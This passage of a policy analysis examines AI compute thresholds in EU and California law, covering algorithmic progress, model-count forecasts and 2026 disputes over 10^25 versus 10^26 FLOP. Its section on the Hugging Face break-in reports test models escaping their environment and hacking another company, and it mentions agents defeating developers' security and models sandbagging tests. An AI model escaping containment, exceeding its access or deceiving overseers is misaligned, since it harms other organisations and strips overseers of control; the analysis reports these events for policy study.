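Their first reason is still partly valid, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model by the same amount as a FLOP of pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Adding the actual post-training FLOP to the total therefore gives a more complete record of the compute used, but can still greatly understate the improvement.

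The exact method of measurement matters less. Heim and Koessler argue that the details aren't critical while training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the 30% error the Commission allows equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

### Who can move the line

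The EU's procedure is the most flexible of those in force. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add other indicators, such as benchmarks.

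California's procedure allows more democratic control but is probably slower, because every change needs a new law. The yearly review at least ensures that changes are considered regularly. The Department of Technology must consider, when making its recommendations, whether developers could tell in advance that a definition would apply to them. This requirement favours simple measures such as compute.

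The FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The July text also directs this official to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These provisions can conflict. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's models above the threshold, the Under Secretary would have good reason to lower it but could not legally do so.

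Heim and Koessler mention two reasonable arguments for raising a threshold. Models just above it may be harmless, and cheaper computation brings in smaller companies that find the rules harder to bear. But they also give better algorithms as a reason to lower it, and conclude that the right direction isn't obvious. A law that allows the threshold to move in only one direction settles this question before the evidence is in.

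Changing the thresholds is also slow. The Under Secretary must review them at least once every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years and another 1.7-fold during the 180-day wait.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs used to develop them. Compute is one such input, so the regulator could cap it as well as set a threshold that triggers scrutiny. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the eight-month doubling rate, algorithms would by then be nearly five times as efficient.

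## What a fixed line catches as chips and algorithms improve

The effect of a compute threshold changes even if the number stays the same. Larger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above the threshold each year. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models below the threshold eventually reach that capability too.

### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) the thresholds will cover. They projected the total compute that developers will use for training, divided it among runs of different sizes based on past patterns, and counted the runs above each threshold:

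| Threshold | End of 2026, median | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |

More models cross each threshold every year than the year before, because developers train many more medium-sized models than very large ones. As all training runs grow, a fixed threshold that only the largest runs once crossed comes to include more of the medium-sized ones.

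Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar result, projecting that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. It counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record, and treats all versions built on one large training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as a single model.

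Both forecasts depend largely on spending. In Epoch AI's central scenario, compute for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and investment in it grows about threefold, so spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Better chips alone would lower the cost of a run slowly. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a run of fixed size takes about eight years to become ten times cheaper, so a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $7 million in about 2032. The spending forecast matters far more. Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if investment stalls, 235 if it follows the trend and 528 if it booms.

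Even counting existing models is difficult. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but it had high-precision estimates for only nine of them. Another 22 models might have been above the threshold. The list already included a model from outside the leading AI companies, made by the oil company Aramco.

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, tens more models were about to cross the EU's threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

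### More capability below the line

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. It will need 10^25 once algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. At one doubling every eight months, that is about 27 months. At five or 14 months per doubling, the ends of the usual interval, it is 17 or 47 months. Other estimates of algorithmic progress widen the range further:

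| What falls tenfold | Assumed rate of improvement | Time needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed number of FLOP | Doubling every 2.5 years (2.24–2.72) | 8.3 years | 7.4–9.0 years |
| Cost of a fixed number of FLOP | 49% a year (36%–66%) | 5.8 years | 4.5–7.5 years |
| FLOP needed for a fixed capability | Doubling every 8 months (5–14) | 27 months | 17–47 months |
| FLOP needed for a fixed capability | Tenfold a year, Ho's best guess (2–50) | 12 months | 7–40 months |
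| FLOP needed for a fixed capability | 1.57-fold a year, from retraining public recipes (1.49–1.65) | 61 months | 55–69 months |

A legislator can thus predict fairly well when a smaller company will be able to afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, but not when 10^25 FLOP will be enough for the same capability. That could happen next year or five years from now.

The pace may also differ between capabilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best performance that models reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. This performance was stable over time on most tasks but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. The stability on most tasks is hard to reconcile with the faster rates in the table. One possible explanation is that a few well-trained early models already performed well, so the best result at each level of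 compute had less room to improve than the typical result. Still, a threshold might remain a good guide to some capabilities long after it stops being one for others.

Better algorithms and larger budgets require opposite changes to the threshold. Over two years, a regulator would have to cut it to one-eighth of its original level to keep tracking a fixed capability at the eight-month halving rate, but raise it about 20-fold to keep covering only the few largest runs. The right change therefore depends on whether the law is meant to track a capability or the leading developers.

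Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. A capability that is dangerous today may be less dangerous in three years if defenders have used similar models to fix vulnerable software, or if society has adapted in other ways. They also suspect that the AI Act misunderstands the role of hardware when it gives more efficient hardware as a reason to change the threshold, because more efficient chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more dangerous.

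A regulator can't keep lowering the threshold forever. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that dangerous models would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and perhaps on a single consumer chip. One A100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. For that chip to train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models, algorithms would have to improve 25,000-fold. That would take about ten years at the eight-month rate, six at the five-month rate and 17 at the 14-month rate. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but the direction is not disputed. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for regulating AI through compute, predicts that hardware and software progress will erode many such measures.

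### Who reaches a new danger first

Pilz and colleagues offer a reason why a fixed threshold might still work. An improvement that everyone can use raises every developer's performance at once, so the developers with the most compute stay ahead and encounter new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance. Both effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described the same pattern for training data.

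Suppose a capability needs 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms, and three developers have fixed budgets of 10^27, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the largest developer gets the capability after 27 months, the middle one after six and a half years and the smallest after eleven years. The middle budget equals the EU's threshold, so regulators would have more than four years to study the capability in a larger model before a model at the threshold has it. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, they would have two years.

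On this argument, a fixed threshold keeps catching the first models with a new dangerous capability as long as the leading developers train above it. By the time a model below the threshold has that capability, another developer has already had it for some time. The threshold therefore works better as an early warning than as a way to stop a capability from spreading.

The warning period may be much shorter than in the example, because developers don't have to wait until they can afford to train a capable model themselves. Some companies publish their models' parameters, and thieves may steal others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best cyber capabilities of any model with downloadable parameters, and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

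The largest developers also don't always discover new capabilities first. Specialised models need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A large developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until after release.

#### If gains depend on scale

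The argument depends on the assumption that better algorithms help runs of every size equally. If they help large runs more, the leaders' advantage grows, and it takes longer before a run below a threshold can reach a given capability. Suppose a set of improvements makes a run of 10^26 FLOP ten times as efficient, and this gain grows with scale as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the gain would be only about fourfold. A model trained with that much compute would then match an old run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, instead of the 10^26 it would match if the gain were tenfold at both scales.

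Improvements whose benefits shrink with scale, as those of some optimisers do, would instead help models below the threshold catch up. There is little evidence on which kind of improvement dominates at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test this, because the models it used as starting points covered too narrow a range of training compute.

#### If extra compute stops mattering

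Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that the leaders will have far more compute but argue that it will buy them less and less. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips, which multiply compute by g_h = 1.4 a year, and better algorithms, which multiply it by g_a = 2.8. Only the leader's spending grows, by a factor of g_i = 3.57 a year. With a scaling law of the usual form, the difference in loss after t years is

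gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [(g_a × g_h)^(−αt) − (g_a × g_h × g_i)^(−αt)]

Here C₀ is the starting compute of about 10^20 FLOP, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The gap starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and shrinks to 0.09 after ten, although by then the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute. The gap shrinks because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss, which no amount of compute can reduce.

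If this convergence extends to capabilities, a threshold will eventually separate models that can do nearly the same things. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when differences are still large a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few developers and learn from their models before similar ones become widespread. After that, they argue, limiting total compute may not be enough to keep advanced capabilities from spreading.

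A small gap in loss can still be a large gap in capability. On OpenAI's sample of code, loss fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026, while the company's models became far more useful. Losses on different texts aren't directly comparable, but a gap of 0.09 is not obviously negligible.

Small differences also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model that is right 95% of the time. In Gundlach and colleagues' benchmark model, the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps. They also expect differences to persist in contests between models, such as attack and defence. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitating human text.

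Their evidence for convergence is strongest for using models. Among commercial models, those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best available. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. So people with small budgets can increasingly use capable models that others have trained, but there is little sign yet that they can train such models themselves.

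### Capability that training compute records badly

A compute count that includes reinforcement learning can still greatly understate how much reinforcement learning improves a model. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's capability index, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the recent pace of frontier models, 22 points is more than a year of progress.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve gradually and thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for later improvements. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 makes that margin look sensible, and possibly too small. Such gaps also make it harder for outsiders to tell which models exceed a threshold. Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark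 scores, but doesn't do this for reasoning models such as o3, because they also use extra computation to answer each question.

Distillation transfers capability from a large model (the teacher) to a smaller one (the student). Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters generated a tenth of those tokens, that took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's broad count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total is still less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the teacher may have taken 10^26 FLOP or more to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and reusing parts of existing models among the ways to get comparable capability from much less training compute.

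A distilled model depends on a larger "teacher" model, which a regulator will in many cases have already examined. This offers little reassurance if the teacher comes from another jurisdiction, or if its developer relies on safeguards that the distilled model lacks.

A threshold on training compute does not count the computation a model does when it is used. A model can write out longer reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation. As an illustration, it suggests that such methods might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training.

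That example fits a rule of thumb Villalobos and Atkinson proposed in 2023, under which halving the training compute and doubling the compute per answer leaves performance unchanged. A hundredfold cut in training compute would then require a hundred times as much compute per answer. This would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users but cheap for a single attack. If a model with 200 billion active parameters normally writes a million tokens on a hard task, it uses 4 × 10^17 FLOP. A hundred times as much would take one H100 about 28 hours at 40% of its peak speed and cost roughly $80 at October 2026 rental prices. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, so the real cost could be several times higher, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

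The substitution has limits. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that the gains from each technique level off, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. But the plateau can be far off, and Ord shows one case in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. Counting this computation toward a threshold would also be awkward, because the total depends on how each user runs the model, which the developer doesn't know when training ends.

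Extra computation also helps models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler point to evidence that some enhancements work better on larger models, in which case the leading models would stay ahead. As with better algorithms, new dangers would still appear first in models above the threshold, but the threshold would become a less and less reliable guide to what a model below it can do.

### Hooker's critique

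Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluding that they were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the argument to policymakers.

Much of the critique concerns small models that outperform larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion.

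The difference is smaller in training compute, the measure used in the laws. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 but was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 was trained on far more text for its size and took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth as much. That is still a gain in efficiency, but much of the difference in size came from Meta using its compute to train on more data instead of training a larger model. Both models were well below 10^25 FLOP, so the example doesn't show a model below the threshold overtaking the best ones above it.

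Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. To choose a good threshold, lawmakers would need to know at what level of compute a particular danger appears. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, and are often based on fewer than 100 models. Some skills, such as writing code, improve predictably with scale, while others improve erratically. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models shows how a threshold can fail to identify risky models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk, while a general model with biological skills could fall outside the rule if biological sequences made up less than half of its training data.

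FLOP also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training, or what happens when a company combines several models and tools in one product. Hooker prefers a threshold that is updated as the field changes and includes measures besides compute.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but reply that a threshold is only a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Most other rules, such as those on discrimination, copyright and privacy, shouldn't depend on compute. More accurate measures are also easier to game, since a developer could more easily make a model underperform on a test than hide the size of a large training run.

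Treating the threshold as a filter answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk better than it answers the objection that the number goes out of date. A filter can tolerate false alarms, because further tests will clear a harmless model. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, there may be no requirement to test it. The EU can designate such a model individually, but it has to find out about the model first.

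Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the GPT-4 era, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Reasoning models have since weakened that claim. OpenAI's o3 outperformed GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was larger and o3 was probably built on a model closer to GPT-4o. However, Epoch AI places all three above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold would have caught them even though compute no longer ranked them by capability.

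## How the 10^26 line fared in 2026

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP took effect in January 2026. By early December, Anthropic had disclosed that most of its new models fell below it, and the state had concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report a break-in by its own models.

### Anthropic's training compute

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. He said these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs for training. McCandlish posted this on X on December 4, the day that Kaplan published the company's loss curve. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), summarises the post. He attributed much of the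 recent progress to better algorithms, and thought progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on them, even if training runs don't grow much.

METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration also supports this. The disclosure is unsurprising under most estimates of algorithmic progress, too. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled every eight months since President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, it has grown about 25-fold, and a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP can now match a 10^26 FLOP run using 2023 methods. The gain would be only fourfold at the rate Patel and Han measured by retraining public recipes, and about 1,200-fold at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. McCandlish gave no figure for the algorithmic gain, so the disclosure does little to narrow this range.

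If Anthropic is unusually efficient, Epoch AI's method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores overestimates the compute used in the company's training runs.

### What the statement leaves out

McCandlish didn't name the models or give their totals. "Most" could include many small models, and it allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of AI model sizes on the forum LessWrong, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeding 10^26 FLOP. On this reading, the models below the threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

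The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on its measure of overall capability. Any of the three could have exceeded the threshold without contradicting McCandlish.

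The total also depends on which training is counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. But 机器之心 describes it as the compute for a single training run, and developers don't always start a new model from scratch. Nesov suspects that Anthropic has kept training some earlier models, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. SB 53 adds the compute from later training to that of the original run, so a count of only the latest stage would be too low.

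The number format is also unknown. In an earlier guess, Nesov assumed that Anthropic trained in 8 bits, but now thinks 16 bits more likely. Chips run about twice as fast in 8 bits, so the format could determine whether the same chips running for the same number of weeks cross the threshold.

Finally, a figure for finished models doesn't include the experiments used to develop their training methods. Renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $190 million at October 2026 prices, but another company with that budget couldn't reproduce a Claude model without knowing how Anthropic trains it.

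Nesov also gives an example of how developers could match a covered model within a year without exceeding the threshold. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available after its pretraining are three times as efficient. A new model of the same quality would then take 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 applies only above that figure, so it would cover the first model but not the second. The compute figure for Fable 5.0 and the threefold gain are both guesses, but a gain of that size in a year is well within the usual estimates.

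backslashN is more worried about international agreements. A proposal called Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that monitoring would cover every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than its authors thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 25,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations. Nesov replies that the size of the problem depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which McCandlish's statement doesn't address.

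### The break-in at Hugging Face

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), none of this triggered California's SB 53, and OpenAI itself made the break-in public.

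The law may have excluded the break-in because the models used too little training compute to count as frontier models, or because the event didn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which the California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the break-in didn't meet the "reporting threshold", which could refer to either the compute threshold or the incident definition.

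McCandlish argues that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. This may be right, but OpenAI has not published the two models' training compute, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data.

The definition of an incident seems to be at least as large an obstacle. SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company is unlikely to do either.

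OpenAI's proposed remedy would also keep the compute threshold unchanged. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits that description, but if the two models were below 10^26 FLOP, they still wouldn't count as frontier models and the amendment wouldn't cover them.

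Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted the earlier SB 1047 instead. That bill also used 10^26, so it would not have covered a smaller model either, but it would have imposed much stronger duties on the models it covered.

SB 53 partly addresses internal models by providing a confidential channel through which large developers can send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries describe what a developer thinks could go wrong, and are different from prompt reports of incidents that have already happened.

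A lower compute threshold would have helped only if the break-in also counted as a reportable incident, and it might not have counted even under Anthropic's proposal. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a threshold of 10^25 and a definition of a critical safety incident that covers theft or malicious alteration of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. An intrusion into another company's computers doesn't obviously fit any of these. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if they do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The escape might qualify, depending on how the models escaped.

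### California's November recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's rules in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, says the order requested recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, but does not list the compute threshold.

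The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more about safety incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

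None of these recommendations mentions a compute figure. They emphasize incident reports and testing during training, which suggests that the state saw the main gap in what SB 53 requires and when, though the compute threshold may also have contributed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* similarly calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, but it also treats which companies to cover as an open question.

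Standards for "all AI companies" would go far beyond SB 53 if the legislature took the phrase literally. All developers would have basic duties regardless of training compute, and a compute threshold would matter only for any additional duties. But the scope could shrink, as it did with SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, which an earlier version had covered. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

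The next administration will decide on any change. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Starting sooner would require a two-thirds vote or another route, such as the budget or an executive order.

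### Anthropic's proposal to use 10^25

According to IT之家, Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, it published a framework that recommended 10^25 for large developers. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company also asked Congress at that time not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law.

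The framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator. The risk report would address every model the developer offers to the public, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

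McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This reasoning is sound, because if two companies train equally capable models, the more efficient one is more likely to stay below 10^26, so a lower threshold is more likely to affect it. But McCandlish didn't say how many Claude models are between the two thresholds. Some could be below 10^25, since "considerably less" than 10^26 doesn't specify how much less. Other companies also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim to be more efficient.

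### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In the October post carried by 24/7 Wall St., he said some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Small companies would then have to pay to comply with rules meant for much more advanced systems, while larger rivals could easily absorb the cost.

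McCandlish's disclosure undercuts the hundredfold comparison, at least for Anthropic. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and some of these models were at the frontier. Sacks's figure may fit the largest training runs better. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model, whose pretraining the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

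On compute alone, Sacks is right that the lower threshold would cover many more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put about 50 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and about 85 at the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models covered in 2026. The number of companies covered would probably grow by less, because some train several models. The forecasts may also undercount the models between the thresholds, because outsiders may have overestimated how much compute efficient developers use and placed some models above 10^26 that are below it.

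The tests for revenue and spending make a large difference to which companies are covered. The table applies SB 53 and Anthropic's June framework to four invented companies, assuming that all their revenue comes from AI:

| Company | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research and development | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |
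| Startup with one very large model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | $600 million | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Large, efficient developer | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $5 billion | $4 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Large developer | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | $4 billion | All duties | Covered |

The strongest argument for Anthropic's proposal is that it would cover a large, efficient developer, which could train some of the world's best models and have no duties under SB 53. The proposal would do this without covering ordinary startups. But it isn't stricter than SB 53 in every case, because it would exempt a startup with a very large model, while SB 53 imposes light duties on that startup.

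A startup could afford to cross the compute threshold long before it met the spending or revenue test. A run of 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s costs about $19 million, so the $1 billion annual research budget that meets the spending test would pay for around 50 such runs. Covered companies could also afford compliance more easily than Sacks suggests. Even if it cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of that research budget, or 2% of the $500 million in revenue that meets the revenue test.

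Sacks's word "eventually" deserves more weight, because the framework would adjust the revenue limit for inflation but doesn't mention adjusting the spending limit, and AI budgets are growing much faster than inflation. A startup that spends $100 million a year and triples its budget annually would pass $1 billion in just over two years. The yearly review could raise the limit but isn't guaranteed to. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that used 10^25 alone, because any startup that could afford a single run of that size could fall under rules written for the largest developers.

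## Ways to keep a threshold meaningful

The dispute between 10^25 and 10^26 is about where to set a fixed threshold. A law could instead update the threshold regularly or use a different measure. Any alternative has to compete with the advantages that made compute attractive. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could see which companies were scaling up pretraining by tracking scarce resources such as chips and energy.

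### Revising the number

The smallest change is to keep counting FLOP and revise the threshold as algorithms improve. The EU and California already have procedures for this, but they leave the size of each change to judgement. A formula written into the law would be faster, and developers would know the threshold years in advance. But to write the formula, legislators would have to choose a rate of algorithmic progress.

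Suppose they want a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to keep tracking whatever capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If they assume that algorithms halve the required compute every d months, the threshold after t years is

T(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−12t/d)

If the true halving time is h months, a model trained exactly at the threshold performs like a present-day run of

10^26 × 2^(12t × (1/h − 1/d)) FLOP

The exponent is zero only if the legislators guessed right. With an assumed halving time of eight months, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 5.5 × 10^23 after five. The table gives the effective compute of a model at the threshold as a multiple of the intended level:

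| True rate of algorithmic progress | Fixed threshold, after 5 years | Formula, after 2 years | Formula, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 5 months | 4,100 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Halving every 8 months | 180 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving every 14 months | 20 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1.57-fold a year | 9.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the formula leaves increasingly capable models outside the law, though far fewer than a fixed threshold would. In the bottom row, it lowers the threshold too far, and a fixed threshold would have been better. After five years, the law would apply to runs that cost about $1 million at October 2026 rental prices and have a nineteenth of the effective compute that legislators had in mind.

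On a logarithmic scale, the formula does better than a fixed threshold whenever the true rate of progress is more than half the assumed rate, so a deliberately slow formula is fairly safe. Halving the threshold every two years would be an improvement as long as algorithmic efficiency grows by at least 19% a year, and Patel and Han measured 57% even in their retraining experiment. The threshold would still lag, however. If the true halving time were eight months, the threshold would be 32 times too high after five years.

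Developers could do little to manipulate such a formula, though they might rush to finish a training run before a scheduled cut if the law exempted existing models. Checking compliance would be no harder than it is now. The regulator could pay for experiments like Patel and Han's each year and use the results to correct the rate, but the experiments' small scale would leave the rate at the frontier uncertain. A break like the one in OpenAI's loss curve could make the formula badly wrong between reviews.

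A formula that adjusts a threshold only for algorithmic progress would also leave out changes in the number and skill of malicious actors, which Heim and Koessler give as another reason to move it.

### A line relative to the largest training run

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning also studied "frontier-connected" thresholds, such as one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that this threshold will cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The forecast count stays roughly level, whereas a fixed threshold covers more new models every year.

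It stays level because the threshold rises with everyone's budgets. Kumar and Manning found that the total compute spent on all runs up to a given size grows roughly in proportion to that size. If the proportion is exact, and the largest run takes a share s of all the compute used to train the year's models, the number of models within a factor of ten of it is

number of models ≈ ln(10) / s ≈ 2.3 / s

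In this simplified formula, the number of models depends on the share of total compute that goes into the largest run, not on the total itself. Kumar and Manning considered shares from 5%, which gives about 46 models, to 50%, which gives about 5. A share of 16%, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, gives 14.

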